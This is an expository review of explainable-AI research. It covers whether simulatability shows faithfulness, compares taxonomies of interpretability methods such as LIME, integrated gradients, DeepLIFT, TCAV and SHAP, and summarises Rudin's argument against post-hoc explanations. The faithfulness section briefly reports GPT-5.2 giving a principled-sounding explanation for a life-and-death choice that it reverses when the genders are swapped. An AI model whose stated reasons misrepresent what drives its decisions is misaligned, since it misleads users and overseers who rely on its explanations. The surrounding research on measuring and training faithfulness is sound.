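Researchers disagree about whether a gain in simulatability is evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be human. On their account, a network's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation that no person can use. Mayne and colleagues treat their normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Hong and Roth state that their results do not show that self-explanations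 are faithful. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals.

Hong and Roth's caution seems right, because an explanation can improve predictions while giving the wrong cause. Suppose a loan model rejects people by postcode, but its explanation cites low income. If poorer applicants mostly live in the rejected postcodes, the explanation will help people predict most decisions. Only applicants with a low income and an accepted postcode, or a high income and a rejected one, would reveal the error, and a sample of real applicants contains few of them. A researcher could invent such applicants, but Mayne and colleagues prefer real records because invented ones can be incoherent. When they used an existing method to generate variations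 on breast cancer cases, it produced medically inconsistent patients.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was unfaithful either, because a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation for two models and found that it would limit even a perfect predictor to a normalised gain of 77.8% for one and 91% for the other. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

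Researchers can also train models to write explanations that pass the simulatability test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let a simulator predict the models' other answers. This training improved the simulator's accuracy on general questions by about 2 points.

Explanations that help on average can also mislead in individual cases. In Mayne and colleagues' study, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One concerned a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

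## Along which dimensions are interpretability methods sorted?

Most taxonomies sort interpretability methods by technical properties, not by what people learn from the explanations, which is what simulatability tests measure. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that present or discuss such taxonomies. The papers shared only three distinctions: built-in or post-hoc interpretability, local or global explanations, and model-agnostic or model-specific methods.

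### The three common dimensions

Built-in interpretability comes from the choice of model. Researchers usually count linear regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and rule lists as interpretable, provided they are not too large. Post-hoc methods such as LIME explain an already trained model. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, distinguish the two by whether the explanation comes from the predictive model itself or from a different one. This distinction fits LIME, but some methods commonly called post-hoc take their explanations directly from the original network.

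A local explanation covers one prediction and a global explanation covers the whole model. Sokol and Flach add "cohort" explanations, which cover a subgroup of the data. Speith argues that the distinction also applies to built-in interpretability, since a single prediction from a very large decision tree can be easy to follow even when the whole tree is not.

Model-agnostic methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas model-specific methods need access to its internals or a particular architecture. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) uses an intermediate category, "hybrid", for methods that need some of a network's intermediate results but not its full architecture. One example is DeepRED, which works backwards through a network and extracts decision trees that link each layer's output to the next layer's.

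Three two-way choices would give eight classes, but Speith applies the last one only to post-hoc methods, so six remain.

### Four more methods

Four well-known methods, together with LIME, show how these dimensions work in practice.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to correct a fault in simpler gradient methods. Their example is a tiny network that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that looks only at that point gives the feature no credit for the output. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

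attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference input. It calculates how much each hidden unit's value differs between the two, then passes contributions back from the output to the features. This takes a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

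Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as "striped", matters to a class such as "zebra". As Schwalbe and Finzel describe it, the user fits a linear classifier that detects the concept from the activations in one layer of the network. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and the derivative of the network's output along that direction measures the concept's influence.

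A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved them if they had one fewer outstanding loan. Schwalbe and Finzel report that researchers want the altered input to be realistic and close to the original, with few changes. They also want the person to be able to make every change, which rules out becoming younger, for example.

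### Functioning, result, format and problem type

The three common dimensions don't describe how a method works. Speith distinguishes five ways a method can work: perturbing the input, using the model's internal structure, modifying the model's architecture, extracting examples, and combining other explanations into a "meta-explanation". SpRAy, a method in Schwalbe and Finzel's survey, seems to fit the last category. It turns local explanations into a global one by clustering heat maps of many single predictions to find patterns in the model's overall behaviour.

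Methods can also be sorted by their result, which may be a surrogate model, a measure of feature relevance or a set of examples. This is separate from how a method works, because perturbing the input can lead to more than one of these results. The output format, such as numbers or pictures, is another dimension, because the same feature relevances can appear as a list or a heat map.

Problem type is the kind of task the model performs, such as classification or regression (predicting a number). Researchers can sometimes extend a method from one type to another. For example, RISE explains image classifiers by dimming random patches of a picture and recording how the model's confidence in a class changes. D-RISE extends this to object detectors, which also predict where an object is, by recording how the whole prediction changes.

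The table places the five methods on all seven dimensions, though published taxonomies classify some of them differently.

| Dimension | LIME | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | TCAV | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Scope | Local | Local | Local | Global | Local |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic | Model-specific | Model-specific | Model-specific | Either, depending on the algorithm |
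| Functioning | Perturbs the input | Uses the model's structure | Uses the model's structure | Uses the model's structure | Perturbs the input, sometimes with the help of the model's structure |
| Result | Surrogate model and feature relevance | Feature relevance | Feature relevance | Relevance of concepts | Altered example |
| Output format | Mixed | Pictures | Pictures | Numbers | Usually text |
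| Problem type | Classification, regression | Classification, regression | Classification, regression | Mainly classification | Mainly classification |

The entries for scope use "local" and "global" in their usual senses, but some researchers use the words differently. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes integrated gradients as both local and global, using "global" for a feature's influence compared with the baseline and "local" for the effect of a tiny change in the feature. Both concern a single input, so they are local in the usual sense.

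### Four ways of building a taxonomy

Speith found that authors combine these dimensions in four ways, and suggests an audience for each:

- **By functioning.** Samek and Müller's 2019 taxonomy has categories for local perturbations, the use of a model's structure and meta-explanations. This suits developers of new methods, who need to know which principles others have used.
- **By result.** McDermid and colleagues (2021) sort methods into feature importance, surrogate models and examples. This suits people choosing a method, who usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Speith thinks laypeople can often follow examples and feature importance, while surrogate models are for readers with a solid background in machine learning.
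- **By conceptual dimensions.** Vilone and Longo (2021) use the three common dimensions and add others, notably output format. This suits people who want a thorough overview, for instance because they plan to do research in the field. Authors can also add dimensions for a particular purpose.
- **Mixed.** Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first separate built-in from post-hoc interpretability, then model-agnostic from model-specific methods. Below that, their categories include simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith recommends this approach to newcomers, because it combines the most important distinctions and the papers that use it cover many methods.

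Speith did not test the taxonomies on readers, so these recommendations rest on what each audience probably wants. The last recommendation is also hard to reconcile with Speith's own warning about mixed taxonomies. The categories at their lowest level appear mutually exclusive, and newcomers are the readers least likely to notice that they overlap. LIME, for example, plausibly belongs in all four of the categories listed above, because it simplifies the model, measures the relevance of features, displays the result visually and explains one prediction.

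Speith's own taxonomy avoids the problem by adding three separate dimensions to the three common ones: functioning, result and output format. A method can also have more than one value on a dimension, so LIME can count as both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance.

### From three categories to 36 attributes

McDermid and colleagues' three categories are easy to remember, but they put LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT under feature importance. Someone who needs to explain a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) can't tell from these categories that LIME is the only one of the three that will work.

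Sokol and Flach list 36 attributes that a method's designers or users should record on a "fact sheet". Nine are functional, such as how much computation the method needs, and ten are operational, such as the knowledge a reader needs. Eleven concern usability, four concern safety (for instance, whether explanations leak training data) and two concern validation.

Their fact sheet for LIME includes warnings that LIME's explanations are not causal and that features in tabular data must already make sense to the reader. It also covers the software, including a problem that a taxonomy would hide by simply labeling LIME "local". By default, the official program sorts numerical features into bins, such as ages 15 to 18, before it generates variations, so the variations resemble a global sample more than a local one. Only the closeness weights counteract this.

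But much of the sheet is less informative. It has separate entries to record that LIME does not account for the order of events, the reader's prior beliefs or the novelty of an explanation. An operational entry and a usability entry both record that the explanations are static. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that some attributes look alike and that a full sheet takes a lot of work, but they reply that the attributes serve different readers and that other people can help complete a sheet over time.

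Speith objects that such a long list no longer provides an overview, but notes that Sokol and Flach weren't directly trying to build a taxonomy. The number of possible combinations supports the objection. Even if each of the 36 attributes had only two values, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. Almost every method would be in its own class, so the scheme would describe methods without grouping them.

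Schwalbe and Finzel tried to unify the existing schemes. They analysed more than 70 surveys, described over 50 of them, and merged their terms into a tree with three main branches, covering the problem, the component that produces explanations, and the metrics for evaluating that component. They then classified more than 50 methods, but their summary table uses only seven criteria, including the three common dimensions. Even with seven criteria, LIME shares a row with SHAP, another model-agnostic attribution method. The full tree is useful for deciding what to ask about a method, but they evidently found far fewer dimensions more practical for comparing methods.

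A small set can miss important differences, however. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have the same entry in every row of the table above, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Take two networks whose inputs are never negative:

A(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)

B(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

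Their outputs are always equal. For the input (3, 1) both give 1, and for the reference (0, 0) both give 0. The attributions are:

| Method | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (with its "Rescale" rule) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

DeepLIFT gives different results because it works through the hidden units, and B has an extra one that stays at zero until x₁ exceeds 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, since two training runs could produce networks that behave identically but receive different explanations. Schwalbe and Finzel's metrics include "consistency", which means that such networks receive the same explanation, but they add that for model-specific methods, dependence on the architecture may even be desirable. It might help a developer who wants to know how a particular network is built.

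A taxonomy can also capture such differences by covering only one small area. Sarpong and Commey cover only local attribution methods and compare them by the mathematical axioms they satisfy. One set of axioms, which includes giving equal attributions to networks that compute the same function, singles out integrated gradients. They caution that the method still depends on assumptions, because each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance.

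### Analysis of a network's internal components

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of circuits inside a network, and heat maps from integrated gradients are both usually post-hoc and model-specific, although they answer different questions. Schwalbe and Finzel's "object of explanation" dimension separates them better. It distinguishes methods that explain how a model processes an input from methods that explain its inner representations, and divides the second group by whether they study single units, directions in the space of activations, or whole layers. TCAV studies directions, while Network Dissection studies units and matches each one to the concept whose labelled image regions overlap most with the regions where the unit is active. Research on circuits would fit less neatly, because it examines both what internal components represent and how the network computes with them.

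Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, keep built-in versus post-hoc interpretability as their main division but define it differently. They call a method "intrinsic" (built-in) if its interpretable components lie on the model's critical computation path, so that modifying them directly changes the output. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, then computes its answer from those concepts alone.

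They put most of the familiar tools of mechanistic interpretability under post-hoc methods and point out a weakness in each:

- Probes are small classifiers that predict from a network's activations whether a concept is present. They can find a correlation without showing that the network uses the concept.
- Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that break activations down into features, of which only a few are active at once. They reproduce the original activations only approximately.
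- In causal interventions, researchers change an internal component and measure the effect on the output. This gives stronger evidence about that component, but it is hard to combine many such results into an account of the whole model.

Gao and colleagues also divide post-hoc methods into behavioural-level methods, such as LIME, and internal-level methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. This closely resembles the old distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. For built-in interpretability they add five design principles, such as aligning a model's internal variables with concepts or splitting the model into modules. Like Speith, they accept that a method may belong in several categories, and they classify each method by the mechanism that does most to make the model interpretable.

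### Explanations that language models write

A language model that explains its own answer doesn't fit well into the original division between models that are interpretable by design and models explained by a separate method. Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme has a category between the two for "self-explaining" models, which produce an explanation as an additional output. They had older systems in mind, such as an image classifier trained together with a second network that writes justifications for its labels. Chains of thought and justifications written after the answer seem to belong there too, usually as local explanations in text form. The category is based on where an explanation comes from, not on whether it is faithful.

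Language models can also put other methods' explanations into words. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose an agent that runs explanation tools and rewrites the results for readers with different expertise. At the top level, their taxonomy replaces the common dimensions with six parts of a data analysis: the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and the channel of communication with the user, which the agent provides. They observe that existing research mostly concerns the model's output, and all five methods in the table of dimensions would fall there.

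Separating communication from output is useful because each can introduce its own errors. An attribution may be faithful to the model while the agent's account of it is misleading or leaves out what matters.

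## Do the taxonomies agree with one another and with themselves?

Two reviews from 2022 checked the published taxonomies for consistency. Speith mainly compared how different authors classify the same method, while Søgaard also checked each taxonomy for internal consistency. Both found plenty of discrepancies. Speith thinks the field can tolerate many of them, whereas Søgaard wants to replace the existing taxonomies with a stricter one.

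### One method under several labels

The table gives Speith's account of how four of the eleven papers in the comparison classify five methods. The four are *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), a 2021 review by Angelov and colleagues, and a survey by Belle and Papantonis. A dash means Speith lists no classification.

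| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Surrogates |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Leveraging structure |
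| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient-based) | Local perturbations |

LIME appears to have three classifications. Speith points out that two of them are the same, because "simplification" here means fitting a simpler model that imitates the original. A newcomer could take the term to mean simplifying the original network, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call "architecture modification". The third label, feature importance, describes what people read off the simpler model, and all three labels are true of LIME.

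Speith finds no overlap between the labels that different taxonomies give to counterfactual explanations, and none for TCAV either. But different labels can both be correct. A counterfactual about a rejected loan is local because it concerns one decision, and example-based because it presents an altered application. Belle and Papantonis even treat counterfactuals as local explanations in their overview and then describe them in their section on simplification.

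Speith defines "meta-explanation" as combining explanations from other methods. TCAV doesn't do this, so the label looks wrong for it under that definition. However, Samek and Müller also use the term for methods that interpret a network's internal representations through concepts that people understand. In that sense, "meta-explanation" and "concept model" mean nearly the same thing.

Speith reports that McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT, but not integrated gradients, as perturbation-based, and that Samek and Müller do the reverse (last two rows). The two papers don't support this. McDermid and colleagues discuss DeepLIFT immediately after integrated gradients, among the gradient-based methods, and never call it perturbation-based. Samek and Müller do put integrated gradients under "local perturbations", but they say this heading includes methods that use gradients and describe integrated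 gradients as one of them. Both papers therefore treat integrated gradients as a gradient method.

A smaller disagreement remains about DeepLIFT. Samek and Müller group it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back from the output to the input by fixed rules and, they say, does not rely on gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues' function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose gradient at x = 2 is zero, shows why this grouping is debatable. DeepLIFT compares x = 2 with a reference of 0. From the reference to x = 2, the input to the hidden unit falls by 2 and the unit's value falls by 1, a ratio of 0.5, so the feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1. One can think of that ratio as a coarse gradient or as the effect of one large perturbation, so two researchers who agree on what DeepLIFT computes could still classify it differently.

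### Faults inside a single taxonomy

Søgaard examined ten taxonomies published between 2018 and 2021 and judged every one of them redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. For most of them, he also posed a "challenge", a question the taxonomy's authors would struggle to answer.

Søgaard calls Molnar's textbook scheme redundant because it treats built-in versus post-hoc and model-agnostic versus model-specific as separate dimensions. Developers train a built-in method together with the model, so it has to suit the model's architecture. No method can therefore be both built-in and model-agnostic, though post-hoc methods can be either model-agnostic or model-specific. A scheme by Carvalho and colleagues has a worse redundancy, because its distinction between "in-model" and "post-model" methods repeats its distinction between built-in and post-hoc ones. Søgaard challenges readers to name a built-in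 method that gives post-model explanations.

Atanasova and colleagues' taxonomy is incomplete. It divides methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based classes, but attention roll-out fits none of them because it doesn't compute gradients, alter inputs or build a simpler model. Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Roll-out combines these weights across layers to estimate how much each input word contributes.

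Kotonya and Toni sort methods into attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation. The first class refers to the part of the model that a method examines, while the other two refer to the form of the explanation. Søgaard cites a method that derives rules from attention weights and therefore belongs in two classes. Søgaard finds a similar inconsistency in Molnar's scheme, which lists interpretable models and feature summaries as different kinds of result, although LIME's linear model is both.

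Some of the charges are weaker. Søgaard objects to Adadi and Berrada's use of "model-agnostic" because a method might work for every model known today but fail on a future one. That is a reason to say which models a method covers, but it hardly makes the taxonomy inconsistent. Søgaard also calls Das and colleagues' scheme redundant because all its gradient-based methods are post-hoc, but concedes that the survey may have left out gradient-based methods that aren't.

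Søgaard also compared the taxonomies with one another. Six of the methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of those six differently. Six methods are a small sample, but differently named categories can't explain the result, because the comparison used only the local/global and built-in/post-hoc distinctions, which almost all the surveys share. Some disagreements are mild, such as the one over LIME, which most surveys list as local and Das and colleagues list as both local and global. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain single predictions but also described how to summarise a whole model with many such explanations, so the surveys may be classifying different uses of LIME.

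### Wording, purpose or contradiction?

Speith's full table covers seven methods. SHAP's labels, "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance", differ only in wording, as do TCAV's, more or less. For counterfactuals and LRP, the labels describe different aspects of the method. One paper calls LRP "pixel-based" because of what its explanations look like, and another puts it under "leveraging structure" because of how it works. The labels for LIME, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differ in both ways. Once the error about DeepLIFT is corrected, none of the seven methods has labels that clearly contradict each other.

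Authors mostly choose different aspects because they have different purposes, and Speith defends their right to do so, comparing this position to explanatory pluralism in the philosophy of science. Speith admits that the discrepancies would be serious failures if the taxonomies were meant as ontologies, strict catalogues of what exists. Speith also argues that different purposes should lead to differences in the details, but these taxonomies disagree about their most important categories.

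The pluralist defence is strongest where taxonomies classify different things. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) observes that some taxonomies classify explanation methods, others classify the explanations an application gives, and a smaller group classifies what users want explained. One scheme of the second type, by Tsakalakis and colleagues, has dimensions for what triggers an explanation and who receives it. LIME has no fixed place on either dimension, since the same LIME explanation could go to an engineer or a customer. Such a scheme can't contradict one that classifies LIME by how it works.

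Two taxonomies with different purposes may well have different categories, but under Nickerson and colleagues' procedure for building taxonomies, the categories within each dimension must still be mutually exclusive. The procedure starts with a "meta-characteristic", a central purpose from which all the categories must follow. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) applies it to 26 visualisations from 20 explanation tools, and its meta-characteristic is how a visualisation conveys the impact of each feature on a single prediction. Speith would accept overlapping categories as long as the author acknowledges the overlap, but most of the mixed taxonomies Speith reviewed contain no such acknowledgement.

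Speith found a false claim in two taxonomies, which a difference of purpose cannot excuse. Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis, allow for local and visual explanations only among model-agnostic methods, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and Minh and colleagues, also allow for them among model-specific methods. Integrated gradients is a counterexample to the first view, because it is model-specific (it needs a network's gradients) but explains one prediction and usually produces a heat map. Søgaard reports another possible false claim in a survey by Danilevsky and colleagues, which describes most attribution methods as global, although an attribution normally divides up one prediction.

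Most of the evidence therefore concerns wording or the choice of aspect, and there are only one or two real contradictions. The mixed categories that Søgaard criticises are a fourth kind of problem, a design fault that can occur even when an author describes every method correctly.

### Speith's three repairs

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing between them. The combined taxonomy adds functioning, result and output format to the three common dimensions. It resolves the conflict over LIME by allowing a method to have several values on one dimension. Speith also adds two output formats to the five in Vilone and Longo's scheme. One is arguments, which present the features that counted for and against a decision. The other is models, for methods that produce a modified model for other explanation methods to use.

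The new scheme works less well for counterfactuals and TCAV. Speith puts both under feature relevance, which gives counterfactuals a third label in addition to the two in the table above. Speith then looks for a way to distinguish the two methods. Counterfactuals refer to features that the model already has, such as an applicant's number of loans, while TCAV measures the relevance of concepts that a user has defined. Subcategories could record this difference, but Speith notes that existing taxonomies differ even more in their subcategories than in their main categories.

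The combined taxonomy offers more labels but no rule for assigning them. Speith envisages a freely searchable database in which, for example, a psychologist could look up every method that displays feature relevance visually. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets would be a starting point. Without such a rule, two contributors could still classify the same method differently, but they would be disagreeing over a single public entry, which is easier to correct than two published surveys.

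Speith's decision tree is inspired by *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which argues that people need a mapping from methods to problems because different groups use AI in different contexts. The first question in Speith's tree might be whether the system already exists or has yet to be designed, which corresponds to the choice between post-hoc and built-in methods. Later questions would concern functioning or result. No question appears twice in Arya and colleagues' tree, but Speith would let questions recur so that people with different purposes could reach the same method by different routes. There could also be separate trees for high-stakes applications and for researchers outside computer science. Speith only outlines the tree and the database, so their usefulness is untested.

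### Søgaard's two dimensions

Søgaard does offer a rule. It breaks every method down into functions of three types. Forward functions run the model on an input, possibly an altered one. Backward functions pass gradients or relevance scores back through it. Inductive functions fit new parameters by minimising an error over a sample. A method is global if it contains at least one inductive function, and otherwise local. It is backward if it contains a backward function, and otherwise forward. This gives four classes, with the examples placed as in the text of Søgaard's paper:

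| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention roll-out, LIME | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP |
| Global | Probing classifiers, TCAV | Methods that use gradients to change or extend the model's weights |

The scheme is meant to prove things about whole classes of methods. For example, Søgaard calls a method faithful if its fitted function has zero error, and infers that only global methods can be unfaithful. On this view, a local method such as integrated gradients computes a quantity directly from the model. People may misinterpret that quantity, but it can't be unfaithful because it doesn't approximate the model.

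LIME is global by this scheme's rule, because it fits a linear model to the black box's outputs on a sample of altered inputs, and Søgaard's examples of inductive functions include linear approximation. Yet Søgaard lists LIME as local and says that the definition makes this clear.

The rule would classify LIME as local if it counted only functions fitted to a representative sample of data. This change fits a remark elsewhere in the paper that global methods typically need such a sample, whereas local ones can work from a single input. LIME needs only one input, because it generates the variations itself.

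But then the result about faithfulness fails. Suppose a black box computes x² and LIME explains its output at x = 0 by sampling the points −1, 0 and 1, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The best straight line is flat at a height of 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 at every sampled point, including the one it is supposed to explain. This explanation is unfaithful by Søgaard's standard. So either LIME is global and the classification is wrong, or LIME is local and local methods can be unfaithful.

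SHAP creates a similar problem for another of Søgaard's results, that no method can be equivalent to one in a different class. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint gain among players. Here the players are the features. Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two features, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 5 with both. The first feature adds 2 on its own and 4 when the second is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The second adds 1 on its own and 3 when the first is present, so its Shapley value is 2.

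KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that McDermid and colleagues describe as a weighted linear regression, gets these numbers by fitting a model. If it uses all four combinations, its line must match the outputs for "neither" and "both", so the two coefficients must add up to 5. Of the pairs that do, 3 and 2 come closest to the single-feature outputs of 2 and 1. Because only KernelSHAP contains a fitted function, the rule puts it in a different class from the averaging formula, even though both produce the same explanation.

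Two more entries conflict with the definitions. A footnote lists concept activation methods, which include TCAV, as forward, although TCAV uses a derivative of the network's output, which requires a backward pass. Søgaard also claims that every method that explains predictions through training examples must be local, but lists TracIn, which measures the influence of training examples, as global. The scheme's definitions are precise enough for a reader to find such errors, which is an advantage over looser taxonomies. The local/global rule still needs rewriting, and the results that depend on it need rechecking.

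### A scheme from category theory

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, complain that earlier taxonomies reflect subjective preferences. They base their own on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. A model or explainer is an arrow that leads from inputs and parameters to outputs and explanations. They can then define each type of explainer by what it takes in, apart from its own parameters:

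| Type of explainer | What it takes in |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc | The trained model's inputs, outputs and parameters |
| Built-in | Entries from a database |
| Model-agnostic | The model's inputs and outputs |
| Model-specific | The model's inputs, outputs and parameters |
| Forward | Data and the model's parameters |
| Backward | Data and the gradient of the training error with respect to the parameters |

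Barbiero and colleagues define "post-hoc" and "model-specific" identically. Under their definitions, a model-agnostic method takes in no parameters, so it can't be post-hoc, yet they give LIME as an example of both a model-agnostic and a post-hoc method. They could use the discarding operation in their mathematics to let a post-hoc explainer ignore the parameters it receives. But if they allowed the same for model-specific explainers, LIME would count as model-specific too.

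The last two rows also have problems. The examples of forward explainers include methods that cover part of a picture and record how the output changes. Samek and Müller correctly describe these as model-agnostic, because running a model on a partly covered picture doesn't require access to its parameters. The examples of backward explainers include saliency maps, which use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, but the definition refers instead to the gradient that training uses to adjust the weights.

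The theory is more helpful for comparing explanations. Barbiero and colleagues show that LIME's bar charts and the heat maps of Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, have the same logical form. Both assign a degree of relevance to each item in a list of features or pixels. If the lists are equally long, converting one explanation into the other loses no information. This supports Speith's decision to treat "visual" as an output format rather than a kind of explanation distinct from feature relevance.

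### Taxonomies since the two reviews

New taxonomies still contain the faults that Søgaard described. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sorts methods for analysing tissue images by the three common dimensions and calls the dimensions independent. But it defines a built-in explanation as part of the model's computation and a model-agnostic method as one that uses only inputs and outputs, so no method can be both built-in and model-agnostic. The error probably does little harm in pathology, where most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

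The taxonomies show some signs of agreement. McDermid and colleagues divided the methods for explaining complex models into feature-importance and example-based methods, and in 2025 Paterakis and colleagues divided post-hoc methods in almost the same way.

Names are a more serious problem in research on measuring the quality of explanations. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reviews eleven surveys of such measures, published between 2021 and 2025. One of them, by Pawlicki and colleagues, identifies nearly a hundred measures and finds that researchers use different names for the same property and the same name for different calculations. The second practice is worse than anything in Speith's table, because a reader who compares two scores with the same name may draw a false conclusion about which method is better. A reader who doesn't know that "simplification" and "surrogate" are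 synonyms may only waste some time.

Sarpong and Commey point out that taxonomies can also disagree because one name, such as LRP or DeepLIFT, can cover several variants with different rules. In their own taxonomy of attribution methods, such a method's entry depends on which variant they treat as standard, so they mark some entries as conditional and give the details in an appendix. Most of the taxonomies that Speith and Søgaard compared give each method a single entry, so two authors with different variants in mind may disagree about DeepLIFT.

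## Is there a clear line between built-in and post-hoc interpretability?

Some researchers argue that courts and hospitals should use only models with built-in interpretability, not post-hoc explanations of other models. For these researchers, the distinction determines which models those institutions should use, as well as how methods are classified.

### The case against explaining black boxes

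Rudin makes the best-known argument of this kind, about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model that imitates the black box. If the surrogate were a perfect imitation, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and Rudin concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

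An imitation can also match a model's outputs while computing them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race may affect its scores only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A linear model can't fully capture a nonlinear effect of age, so ProPublica's model may have given race a weight to make up the difference.

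Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look nearly the same, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges.

Rudin adds that complicated models lead their users to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see it if the model were transparent.

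The argument from imperfect imitation applies only to surrogates. An analyst might prove, for example, that a network never lowers its risk score when the number of past offences rises. That statement would be true of the network but contain too little information to replace it. Users can also catch some of a surrogate's wrong explanations by running both models on the case in question and comparing their outputs. This check fails when the models produce the same output for different reasons, so the COMPAS example is a more serious objection than the missing 10%.

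### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin's advice would be hard to follow if interpretable models made many more mistakes. Rudin calls it a "myth" that they necessarily do, and criticises a chart by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

One counterexample is a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, but no company could make much money by selling it. Another example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding faults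 in the data and reprocessing it.

Rudin's claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. It mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. For images, where deep networks perform much better than older methods, Rudin says only that developers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, attribute much of the gap to how people do research and buy software. Most researchers pursue only predictive performance, so interpretable models are always catching up. Most companies can't build a custom interpretable model, so they choose between a basic one, such as a decision tree, and an off-the-shelf neural network that performs better. More research could narrow this part of the gap, but constraining a model to be interpretable can itself lower performance.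 Gao and colleagues point out that if a concept bottleneck model has to base its answer on a fixed list of concepts, it may lose useful information that the list doesn't cover.

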